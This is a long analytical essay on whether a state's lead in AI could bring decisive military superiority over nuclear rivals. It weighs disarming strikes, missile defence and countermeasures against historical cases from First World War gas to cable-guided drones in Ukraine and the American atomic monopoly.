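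Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs so far that a state could afford about 100,000 space-based interceptors, along with thousands of cheap ones on the ground. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 could intercept about 60 missiles launched together. That would be far too few to stop a whole arsenal, but might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike. The total cost depends almost entirely on how far automation could lower the price of each interceptor. At $10 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $1 trillion, roughly a year of American defence spending, and at $1 million each, $100 billion.

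Interceptors that target warheads coasting through space can be fooled by decoys. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so the defence must tell them apart or shoot at both. AI might help the defence distinguish them, but the attacker can alter its decoys too. Fearon also points to missiles that change course unpredictably during flight. He thinks a perfect shield faces even greater obstacles than a disarming strike.

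A leader who trusted a poor missile defence could be in more danger than one who had none. The Nautilus Institute's *The Role of Missile Defense in North-East Asia* warns that leaders who overrate their defences might take actions that provoke missile attacks the defences cannot stop.

### What confidence an attack would need

A rough calculation for a surprise attack on China shows how the routes combine. Suppose two Chinese submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 loaded silos, and a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 80 mobile launchers in their garrisons. Treating these outcomes as independent gives a 30 per cent chance that no long-range missile survives. If each submarine carried 12 single-warhead missiles and a defence stopped 90 per cent of the warheads launched, the chance that none reached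 the United States would be 83 per cent.

If China launched its silo missiles on warning, the same defence would face 100 warheads. About ten would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be less than one in 30,000. The example also leaves out China's shorter-range nuclear missiles, which could hit Japan and American bases in the Pacific. Pimpale notes that Britain and France, as NATO members, might retaliate with their own arsenals if China attacked the United States.

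A leader would have to believe these probabilities before ordering a strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that most leaders would not attack without complete certainty. Even if a strike destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining warheads, about 30 in China's case, could still cause terrible damage. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's estimate of where every Chinese weapon was. Even a president who did would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on the basis of that estimate.

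Fearon objects that nobody can reliably estimate the odds of an untested kind of attack. This is persuasive about the strike as a whole, but an attacker could test parts of it. An AI system could predict each launcher's position every morning, and analysts could check some predictions against later images. A year of correct predictions would be evidence that the tracking works. But analysts wouldn't know to check for launchers that never left their tunnels, so the attacker might be wrong about *n* as well as *p* in the formula.

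The risk a leader would accept also depends on what the leader values. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, and states already at war, might tolerate the loss of a city or two. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply to a reader, that a democratic government would attack only if it were practically certain to avoid a catastrophic response, whereas an actor that could rebuild quickly from copies would need a much smaller advantage. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and to a wish not to start another war.

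Fearon therefore thinks a deliberate surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) see an incentive for preemption if conventional weapons become able to paralyse a retaliatory force. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire.

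### Building an answer in time

The timing rule asks whether the defender's answer arrives before the attacker's new force. These are only rough estimates of how long each answer would take:

| Countermeasure | What it protects against | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out more submarines and launchers | surprise attack | days to weeks |
| Launch on warning, or wider launch authority | strikes on silos and leaders | days to months, if warning sensors exist |
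| Nets, decoy trucks and recorded submarine noise | detection | weeks to months |
| More warheads on existing missiles | missile defence | months to a few years |
| Weapons hidden on enemy territory | missile defence | months to years |
| Submarines in lakes | detection at sea | years |
| Nuclear torpedoes | missile defence | about a decade |

Russia's Poseidon is a very fast, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean. Fearon cites it as a response to American missile defence, and notes suggestions that Russia might hide such weapons on the seabed. Russian television revealed the project in 2015, and in October 2025 Vladimir Putin said a Poseidon had run on its reactor in a test. A state that started developing such a weapon only after its rival gained a lead of a few months would finish far too late, unless AI also sped up the work.

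Fearon's chapter also includes Andrew Lim's idea that, if the oceans became transparent, states could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow. The lakes' size and depth limit how useful this would be. If each warhead covered a 5-kilometre radius, as in the earlier example, an attacker could cover Lake Superior with about 1,050 warheads, Lake Baikal with about 400 and Lake Qinghai with about 60. Lake Qinghai is also no more than about 30 metres deep. Ohio-class submarines sit too low in the water to pass through the locks that lead to Lake Superior, so the United States would probably have to build a smaller kind on the shore.

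A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Fearon reasons that a country unable to keep out drugs might not be able to keep out bombs, and Ukraine's drone operation shows that smugglers can get weapons into a country at war. But a government that hid a bomb abroad would have to trust the people guarding it, and its discovery could start a war. Goldstein and Salib describe a cruder option, in which a weak state threatens to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile shield could prevent.

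Pimpale believes that the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next, and he estimates that the attacker could break out of mutual deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. This assumes that the two sides' tasks are equally hard, but the defender's nets and decoys are easy to make, while the attacker's satellites and interceptors take years to build. Lin adds that the defender knows its own weapons better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures against them, and Geist expects AI to be most useful for that work.

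But the defender has to notice the danger before it can respond. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might pass off orbital weapons as a constellation of data centres. Software that finds launchers in existing satellite images could remain secret. Winter-Levy warns that American progress on such software might be almost invisible to rivals, so a state might go on using hiding places that no longer worked. The safest policy for a defender is to improve concealment before any evidence of a breakthrough appears.

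China's expansion shows that a slower response can also work. Lieber and Press suggested in 2006 that the United States might soon be able to disarm Russia or China, an argument that Ludvik (2017) describes in *Article Review 88* as a challenge to established thinking. China then had roughly 200 warheads and now has three times as many, in more silos and on more trucks. Lieber and Press may still have been right about the technology. They think powerful states can still protect their arsenals but weaker ones will struggle to.

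*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about an American lead in AI. China could probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and its existing weapons would give it time to build better-protected ones. Small nuclear powers are much more vulnerable to a disarming strike. If such a state had 20 long-range weapons and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 18 per cent of the time. With a missile defence that stopped 96 per cent of the surviving weapons, the chance of any landing would fall below 1 per cent, provided the attacker had counted the state's weapons correctly. North Korea could still bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

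## How rivals have answered new weapons

Adding warheads and putting nets over missile launchers are nuclear examples of how rivals have responded to new weapons in most wars. A new weapon first surprises the side it is used against, whose soldiers and scientists then study survivors' accounts, wreckage and captured specimens. Commanders find simple tactical countermeasures, such as spreading troops out or moving at night. Engineers take longer to develop technical ones, such as a jammer or a mask. Finally, factories produce copies of the weapon, and the side that introduced it needs countermeasures of its own.

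Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, describe the history of military innovation as a long series of these exchanges. They add that a state that wants the same power for itself, for instance to control distant seas, cannot rely on countermeasures and has to copy the weapon or invent a better one. In the timing rule, countermeasures determine *A* and copying determines *L* + *C′*.

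### Gas and chaff

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian soldiers who had no protection. Many died and the rest fled, leaving a gap about six kilometres wide in the line. The German high command regarded the attack as a trial and kept few reserves nearby, so its troops advanced about three kilometres and dug in. A deserter had warned the French a week earlier, but their commanders did nothing.

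On 24 April 1915, two days after their first large chlorine attack at Ypres, the Germans gassed Canadian troops, some of whom breathed through wet cloths. Within about two weeks the British army was handing out pads soaked in chemicals that neutralised chlorine, and by early July all its troops in France had a much more effective gas hood. Britain released chlorine at Loos on 25 September, and some of it blew back over its own men. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone did not protect against it. The French took 11 months to make their own and the British 14, partly because Germany had the strongest chemical industry in the world.

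Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 per cent of military deaths, and did not change who won. A countermeasure helps only those who can make and distribute it. More than half of the dead were Russian, because the Russian army was slow to supply good masks.

A countermeasure can be designed to defeat a specific weapon, as chaff was for German radar. In 1943 German guns and night fighters relied on radar with a wavelength of about 53 centimetres. Metal strips half a wavelength long reflect radio waves especially well, so a bundle of 27-centimetre foil strips looked like a bomber on a German screen. Britain had the strips by 1942 but held them back for more than a year because Germany could use the same method against British radar. German scientists had also discovered the method, and their leaders had kept it secret for the same reason.

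The Royal Air Force first dropped strips of foil to jam German radar on the night of 24 July 1943, over Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. The Germans soon stopped trying to guide each fighter to a single bomber. Instead, controllers broadcast the course of the whole bomber stream, and pilots hunted by eye in the light of searchlights and fires. On 23 August the RAF lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, nearly 8 per cent, although Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight. The Germans then fitted their fighters with a new radar that the short strips barely affected, because its wavelength was over three metres. In March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of 795 aircraft, nearly 12 per cent, in a single raid on Nuremberg.

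In July 1944 a German crew landed one of the new radars in England by mistake, and the RAF soon had longer foil strips to jam it. The easy advantage the strips gave in the first raid had lasted about a month. They greatly reduced British losses in the destruction of Hamburg, but Germany fought on for nearly two more years.

### The V-1 and V-2

Germany fired its first V-1, a small pilotless jet carrying a bomb, at London on 13 June 1944. It launched about 10,000 at England, killing around 6,000 people. But the V-1 flew in a straight line at a steady height and speed, so a machine could calculate where it would be when a shell arrived. In mid-July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast and gave them American radar, electronic gun-aiming computers and shells that exploded when they came near a target. The guns' success rate rose from 17 per cent in the first week to 74 per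 cent in the last. On 28 August only four of more than 90 V-1s reached London. Allied armies overran the main launch sites a few days later.

The Allies could not shoot down Germany's V-2 ballistic missile, which fell faster than sound. Germany fired V-2s from 8 September 1944 until 27 March 1945, when the Allies were overrunning the launch areas. The missile kept its advantage for as long as Germany could fire it, but it did not change the outcome of the war. About 1,100 V-2s hit England and killed about 2,750 people, or two to three per missile. The warheads of all the roughly 3,200 V-2s that Germany fired weighed less than the bombs the RAF dropped on Dortmund on one day in March 1945.

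The V-2 failed because it was inaccurate, expensive and carried only a tonne of explosive. Its technology became far more important after the war, when the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear warheads on missiles developed from it.

### Drones in Ukraine

In 2023 both armies in Ukraine began using large numbers of piloted camera drones, and jamming became the main technical defence against them. Russia was the first to get around the jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage*. These drones appeared at the front in spring 2024. In early 2025 they helped Russia cut the supply roads of the Ukrainian force that had seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine gave up nearly all of that territory in March.

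Ukraine copied the idea of guiding drones by cable within about a year. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided models now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cable-guided models make up about 60 per cent of Russia's camera-guided drones, according to a New Scientist article that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarises.

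Roy Gardiner of the group Defense Tech for Ukraine told New Scientist that the most reliable defence against drones guided by cable had been tunnels of netting over important roads. Ukraine has also begun using a fence that cuts the cables. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes how it works. When a microphone detects a drone overhead, a moving wire with hooks catches the cable and drags it to a cutter. Two people can set up a pair of 50-metre sections in under an hour. The makers claim that the fence cuts 95 per cent of cables, but Gardiner says nobody has yet shown how well the microphone picks out drones in the noise of battle.

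Russia has extended cable guidance to the Molniya, a drone that flies at about 50 metres and is hard to detect. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) cites a Ukrainian presidential adviser who noticed an increase in these cable-guided drones in November.

A shortage of optical fibre may slow the next round of adaptation more than a lack of ideas. The price of good fibre rose from about $4 a kilometre in the spring to nearly $30, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material* (2026). The cable for a drone with a 30-kilometre range can now cost almost $1,000, and some Ukrainian drone makers are considering a return to wireless control through satellite terminals. China makes more than half the world's fibre. Russia buys it centrally in bulk,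 while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and intermediaries buy separately.

Neither side has turned a lead in this contest into victory. By late November 2026, the front lines had moved very little in two years, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. Ukraine's most successful recent operation recovered 277 square kilometres. Cable-guided drones may have served mainly to keep the line where it was.

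### What sets the pace

| Weapon | Time to an answer that worked | Time to the enemy's own version |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 11 weeks | 5 months |
| Chaff | 4 weeks | 4 months |
| V-1 | 11 weeks | 4 months (an American copy) |
| V-2 | none during the war | 4 years (a Soviet copy) |
| Cable-guided drones | only partial after 2½ years | about a year |

Defenders responded quickly when they could see how a new weapon worked and already had most of what they needed to counter it. Germany countered chaff with its existing fighters and radios, and Britain added better equipment to its existing guns. The V-2 was too fast for any gun or aircraft of 1944 to hit, so this kind of improvisation was impossible. Defenders also responded sooner when the attacker first used a weapon on a small scale. At Ypres, Germany showed the Allies what gas could do without having enough troops to take advantage of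 it.

In three of the five cases, the defender found an effective answer in four to 11 weeks, without first matching the weapon. American AI models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, which would have been more than enough time for each of those answers. A rival with weaker AI might similarly neutralize a new weapon long before its own AI catches up.

AI could speed up the development of both new weapons and countermeasures. The leader could use it to predict likely countermeasures and redesign its weapons before revealing them, then keep them secret until it had enough to win quickly. A defender could use AI to examine wreckage overnight. The leader gains more from secrecy and large numbers, which fits Britain's decision to hold back chaff, but large stocks are hard to hide.

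A weapon can decide a war if it does enough damage before the enemy can respond. In 1866 Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks. Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that they could reload lying down, while Austrian soldiers stood up to load from the muzzle. Austria knew about the rifle, which Prussia had adopted 25 years earlier, but could not rearm its army during such a short war. Prussia also had better staff officers and made better use of railways, so the rifle was only part of the reason it won.

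### The Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq supports the claim better than any of the world-war weapons do. Iraq found no answer to American precision bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights during the 43-day war, although it hid its mobile missiles well. William Perry, who had overseen Pentagon research in the 1970s, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1991 that the new systems had given American forces a revolutionary advance in capability. In his account, precision guidance, better sensors and communications, and weapons that suppressed air defences multiplied one another's effect.

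In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed the claim that technology alone explained the coalition's tiny losses in the 1991 Gulf War. If it did, he argued, units with older equipment should have suffered more, but US Marines attacked in 1960s-model M60 tanks and lost very few of them. Many Iraqi vehicles also survived the bombing and fought back, so air power had not simply removed the enemy before the ground war began.

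Biddle attributed the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War to the interaction between advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The loose sand could not stop an American shell and made the tanks easier to spot. Iraqi units also failed to post enough lookouts, so attackers caught crews outside their vehicles. Thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and blowing sand, let the Americans exploit such mistakes before the Iraqis could correct them.

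He tested the idea with a computer model of the battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed much of an Iraqi brigade on 26 February with very few losses. Simulated American losses rose sharply when the analysts took away the Americans' advanced equipment, and also when they kept the equipment but corrected the Iraqi errors. The result depends on how well the model represents combat, but it fits the Marines' experience, because older tanks can also defeat an enemy that makes enough mistakes.

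The 1999 Kosovo war supports Biddle's side of the dispute. Serbian forces used decoys and concealment against NATO aircraft armed with similar precision weapons, and shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a type of Soviet missile that had entered service in 1961. NATO found far fewer destroyed tanks in Kosovo than its pilots had reported. These countermeasures saved much of Serbia's army, but Serbia still withdrew from Kosovo after 78 days of bombing.

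In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition would very probably have won with older weapons, but with heavier losses. A lead of 20 or 30 years can therefore let a state defeat a badly prepared army with very few losses. It is unclear how much smaller the advantage would be against an army that dug in properly, and an army would not need a frontier AI model to get advice on digging in and posting lookouts.

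### The conquest of the Americas

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses, a few cannon, and steel weapons that the Aztecs could not make. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Europeans with a broad technological lead destroyed powerful states in Mexico and elsewhere, and anyone who doubts that a lead in AGI would be decisive has to account for those cases.

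The Spanish victory over the Aztecs depended on Indigenous allies and smallpox as well as steel, horses and guns. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred Spaniards. He returned with tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states that opposed Aztec rule. Before he returned, smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, because nobody there had immunity. The Spaniards were largely spared because most had survived the disease as children.

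The Aztecs also adapted. They learned to move their canoes in zigzags to avoid cannon fire, fixed captured swords to poles to fight horsemen, and planted stakes in the lake to trap Spanish boats. They lacked the time, the materials and eventually the people to do more. The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. They became expert horsemen, drove out the Spaniards around 1600 and kept most of their land for more than two centuries.

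The comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weakest for nuclear rivals. The Aztecs had never seen iron weapons or horses, whereas China builds nearly the same AI models as the United States a few months later and can already destroy American cities. The comparison still has some value even though disease and local allies helped Cortés, because a leader in AI might benefit from both. *Situational Awareness* lists bioweapons among the things a superintelligence might provide, along with a cure that its owner could withhold. A leader in AI might also recruit its rival's neighbours, as Cortés did. But these advantages would come from particular weapons and alliances, and each would need its own evidence.

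In later colonial wars, too, the outcome depended on what the defender could obtain. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost 48 men. Two years earlier, at Adwa, Ethiopia had destroyed an Italian army after buying large numbers of modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas. Every European army had gas masks by then, but most Ethiopian soldiers had neither masks nor shoes, and Italy occupied their capital within eight months.

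### What the record can prove

Gas, chaff and the V-weapons are weak evidence that new weapons never decide wars. People remember them partly because enemies found answers to them, and historians have the most to write about countermeasures in long wars, which no early advantage settled. Even if the five weapons had been picked at random, their failures would prove little. If 45 per cent of new weapons decided their wars, a random five would all fail to do so about one time in 20.

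People may also stop calling a weapon a wonder weapon after it succeeds. In 1453 Ottoman cannon helped Sultan Mehmed II take Constantinople in under eight weeks, although its land walls had resisted besiegers for a thousand years. Engineers answered with low, thick, angled fortifications, but these took decades to spread. Cannon then became ordinary equipment, and few people now call them wonder weapons. The atomic bomb is the most important modern example, and the American monopoly on it is the best test of what such a weapon can achieve politically.

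Past leads between major powers were also mostly narrow. Germany led in rockets in 1944 but was behind in radar, bomber production and nuclear research, so the Allies could offset a weakness in one field with strength in another. Aschenbrenner accepts that a state can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still preserve the military balance. He claims that superintelligence would put its owner ahead in all research at once, including research on ways to defeat the rival's countermeasures. No major power has ever had such a lead over another.

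The nearest precedents are the colonial wars, in which one side was ahead in metallurgy, shipbuilding, firearms and much else. Those wars mostly support the view that a broad technological lead is decisive. However, the gaps were generations or centuries wide, so the wars are relevant to a lead of a few months only if AI can pack decades of weapons development into that time. That depends on how fast laboratories, factories and armies can work, which the history of countermeasures cannot show.

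A broad lead would also not eliminate every cheap countermeasure. Nets stop drones designed by machines as well as those designed by humans, until someone builds a drone that can get through them. A much more capable designer would presumably build one sooner, and the defender would then need a new countermeasure against an opponent that thinks faster.

### Why copying has become harder

For most of the twentieth century, rivals copied new weapons quickly. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, in December 1906, and Germany had an equivalent in service in under three years. Gilli and Gilli argue that rivals can no longer copy so quickly, at least for the most advanced weapons. They contrast the German programme with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, and they judge that it still fell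 short, even though China had a modern economy, access to world markets and an enormous cyber-espionage effort.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts might interfere with each other. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts and 45 billion among 300,000. Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

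A state copying a weapon needs much more than the drawings. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning engineers learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Civilian industry helps less than it once did. Carmakers could switch to making tanks and aircraft engines during the First World War, but in the 1990s Japan, then a leader in electronics, built a fighter that was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much per aircraft.

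One of Gilli and Gilli's examples also shows a way around the problem. Soviet spies learned about the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought better tools from companies in Japan and Norway. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade as a way technology spreads. It adds that states sign non-proliferation treaties because technical difficulty alone does not stop weapons from spreading. Michael Horowitz, whom Gilli and Gilli count among the scholars who think hardware is easy to copy, published a reply with Shahryar Pasandideh (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019).

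China has also advanced since 2019. An opinion piece in The Spectator, *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, argues that China has matched or even passed the West in military technology. It opens with Pakistan's boastful claims to have shot down Indian aircraft in May 2025. Pakistan flew Chinese-built fighters in that battle, but they were not stealth aircraft, so the fight is poor evidence about copying the F-22, though it does suggest that a state may not need a perfect copy to be dangerous.

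If Gilli and Gilli are right, a rival could need many years to copy a complex weapon even after its AI had caught up, which would make *C′* longer than *C* and the window of superiority much longer than the AI lead. The leader would be slowed too, since a state with excellent designs but few experienced shipbuilders can't easily build submarines. They cite a finding that shipyard workers need six to eight years to approach full productivity.

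A rival that stole an AI model might also get any unwritten engineering know-how it contained, the kind that has protected the leaders in stealth and submarines. The rival would still lack the machine tools and skilled workers.

### Preparing for a rival's lead

A rival can attack a weapons programme before it produces any weapons. In 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear research, and British bombers hit the V-2 test centre at Peenemünde. Both programmes resumed after delays of weeks or months. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar options against AI, from covert hacking that spoils a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Under the timing rule, successful sabotage lengthens the leader's conversion time or shortens its lead. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, discusses how a target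 might protect itself, threaten retaliation or reassure its rival, and notes that it may be hard to tell who carried out a covert attack.

A state can also plan to survive a period in which its rival is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller propose such a plan for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April 2026. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it with enough forces left to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. They do not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. The plan is meant to work whichever course AI development takes, so it suits a country that fears losing its lead as well as one that has already lost it.

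Writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI do better in the end than the winner.

The history of countermeasures gives some support to a rideout strategy, because preparation helped states respond sooner. British intelligence learned of the V-1 in 1943, and Britain ordered the American radar and gun-aiming computers months before the first V-1 flew. Without those orders, the gunners could not have mastered the V-1 within weeks of moving to the coast. But Britain also knew about the V-2 in advance and still had no defence against it. A state that adopts this strategy has to spend money on countermeasures to weapons that may never appear, and a weapon it did not foresee can still surprise it. It can reduce that risk by funding measures that help against many weapons, such as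 spare communications, dispersed bases, deep stocks and factories that can change products quickly.

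## What military superiority could make a rival do

If a rival's preparations fail, the leading state's forces can beat the rival's for a time. What the leading state gains depends on whether it wants to destroy the rival's forces, conquer its territory or compel its government. Destroying a target takes weapons that reach it and work, and conquering territory takes forces that can move in and stay. A government is compelled only if its rulers decide that giving way is better than holding out. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, but Iraq conceded nothing and expanded its nuclear programme in secret. In 1945 the Allies conquered Germany and abolished its government, while Japan's government surrendered before anyone had invaded its main islands.

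Decisive military superiority requires little more than the ability to destroy. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, also requires the ability to dominate other states, and a state dominates others only if they do what it wants. Conquering China would mean occupying a country of 1.4 billion people, so in practice dominating a major power would mean compelling its government to comply.

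### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union could not answer an atomic attack with one of its own, which put it in roughly the same position as a nuclear state today that had lost its arsenal to a disarming strike. The period is therefore the closest test of what a state can get from a rival that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

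The American nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. It held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all from one group based in New Mexico.

Washington wanted Moscow to let the countries of Eastern Europe choose their own governments, accept international control of atomic energy, withdraw its troops from Iran and leave Western access to Berlin open. Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946, but Washington had made no clear atomic threat, and Iran had offered Moscow an oil concession. Elsewhere Washington got very little. Communists took full control of Poland, Hungary and, in February 1948, Czechoslovakia. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control. On 24 June 1948 it cut the roads,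 railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Western aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet pilots harassed the transports but did not try to shoot them down, and fear of the bomb may be one reason. The American atomic monopoly may have helped Washington hold West Berlin, but it did little to make Moscow give up territory it had already taken.

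One explanation for why the United States did not strike is that it had too few bombs. A war plan of May 1948 called for dropping 50 bombs, the entire American stock, on 20 Soviet cities. A year later an American military committee studied an attack on 70 cities with 133 bombs. It estimated that, even if every bomb hit its target, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect this to bring about the surrender of a country that had just won a war in which it lost some 27 million people.

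Soviet conventional strength made the shortage of bombs a bigger problem. American planners believed Moscow could mobilise 245 divisions and send 120 of them into Western Europe, while the US Army had about ten. The planners assumed that Western forces would retreat as far as the Pyrenees, so the United States would probably have lost its allies in Europe if it had launched an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

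Moral and political restraint, which Winter-Levy emphasises in the 80,000 Hours interview, also mattered. In July 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children, and he kept the stockpile in civilian hands. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants if someone gave the order.

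The shortage of bombs explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 better than it explains why it did not attack later. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, and the United States still did not attack. Soviet bombs could reach Western Europe by then, so this case does not show that restraint alone prevented an attack either, but it suggests that a larger American arsenal in 1947 would not have been enough to start a war.

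A monopoly on superintelligence would give the leader advantages that the atomic monopoly did not. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but couldn't hold territory or stop an army that had already reached Paris. If superintelligence brought the robot armies and missile defences that Aschenbrenner expects in Situational Awareness, the leader would have enough weapons and a front line it could defend. Whether it used them with restraint would depend on who governed it.

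Other differences from the American atomic monopoly favor the rival. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas China now has hundreds and Russia has thousands, so the leader would first have to disarm its rival with a strike that probably can't be made reliable. The atomic monopoly also lasted four years, about seven times as long as the present American lead in AI models, and Washington spent much of that time deciding what it wanted from Moscow. An AI adviser could draft a list of demands in minutes, but a president, a legislature and allied governments would still have to agree on which of them were worth a war.

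### Wrestling matches and auctions

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match. Size, strength and skill decide the result, so a strong state can win even if it cares less about what is at stake. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is.

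Suppose two states in a dispute keep raising the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. A state that weighs only expected losses will accept a probability of war of up to *V*/*C*, where *V* is what it would lose by giving way and *C* is what it would lose in the war. If the dispute is worth 1 to the leader and 10 to its rival, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the leader will accept a risk of up to 1 per cent and the rival up to 10 per cent, so the leader should back down first. If AI gave the leader a missile defence that cut its losses from 100 to 20, it would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent, still less than its rival. It would have to cut its losses below 10 before it would accept a risk above 10 per cent.

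In this model, better tanks and drones do not change either side's limit unless they reduce the damage from nuclear war, but they can change who has to bid next. If the leader destroys an invading fleet with conventional weapons, the rival must either accept the defeat or become the first to use nuclear weapons. The model assumes that each government knows how much the other cares. In a real crisis, both would have reason to exaggerate, and one might bid too high by mistake.

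### North Korea and Taiwan

North Korea is Fearon's main example. The United States has thousands more warheads, but he finds no sign that this advantage has enabled it to make the Kim family stop developing nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that North Korea resists coercion even though the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of its own.

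North Korea's history before it had nuclear weapons makes it harder to say how much of its safety comes from them. Nobody invaded it in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China, and its artillery could bombard Seoul, a danger that Fearon acknowledges. In 1994, before North Korea was known to have a usable bomb, the United States considered bombing its main nuclear site and decided against it. So a poor state can sometimes deter a rich one without nuclear weapons, which is a further difficulty for the claim that AI superiority would be decisive.

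In a war over Taiwan, Chinese and American interests would be harder to compare. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so military strength would decide a war between it and China alone. If the United States intervened, the outcome could depend on which side would accept a greater risk of nuclear war. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has said it would use force to prevent independence. No treaty obliges the United States to fight for the island, but it depends on Taiwanese chips, and its Asian allies would judge its promises by what it did.

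Fearon thinks that if China had the AI lead, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide whether to escalate over an island it had already failed to protect. If the United States had the lead, it might be able to sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Fearon expects AGI to favor defenders in conventional war, because attackers expose themselves when they advance. So an American lead might well stop China from taking Taiwan. It would be much less likely to make Beijing recognise Taiwan as independent, because the United States would have to take the next step and China would probably accept more risk.

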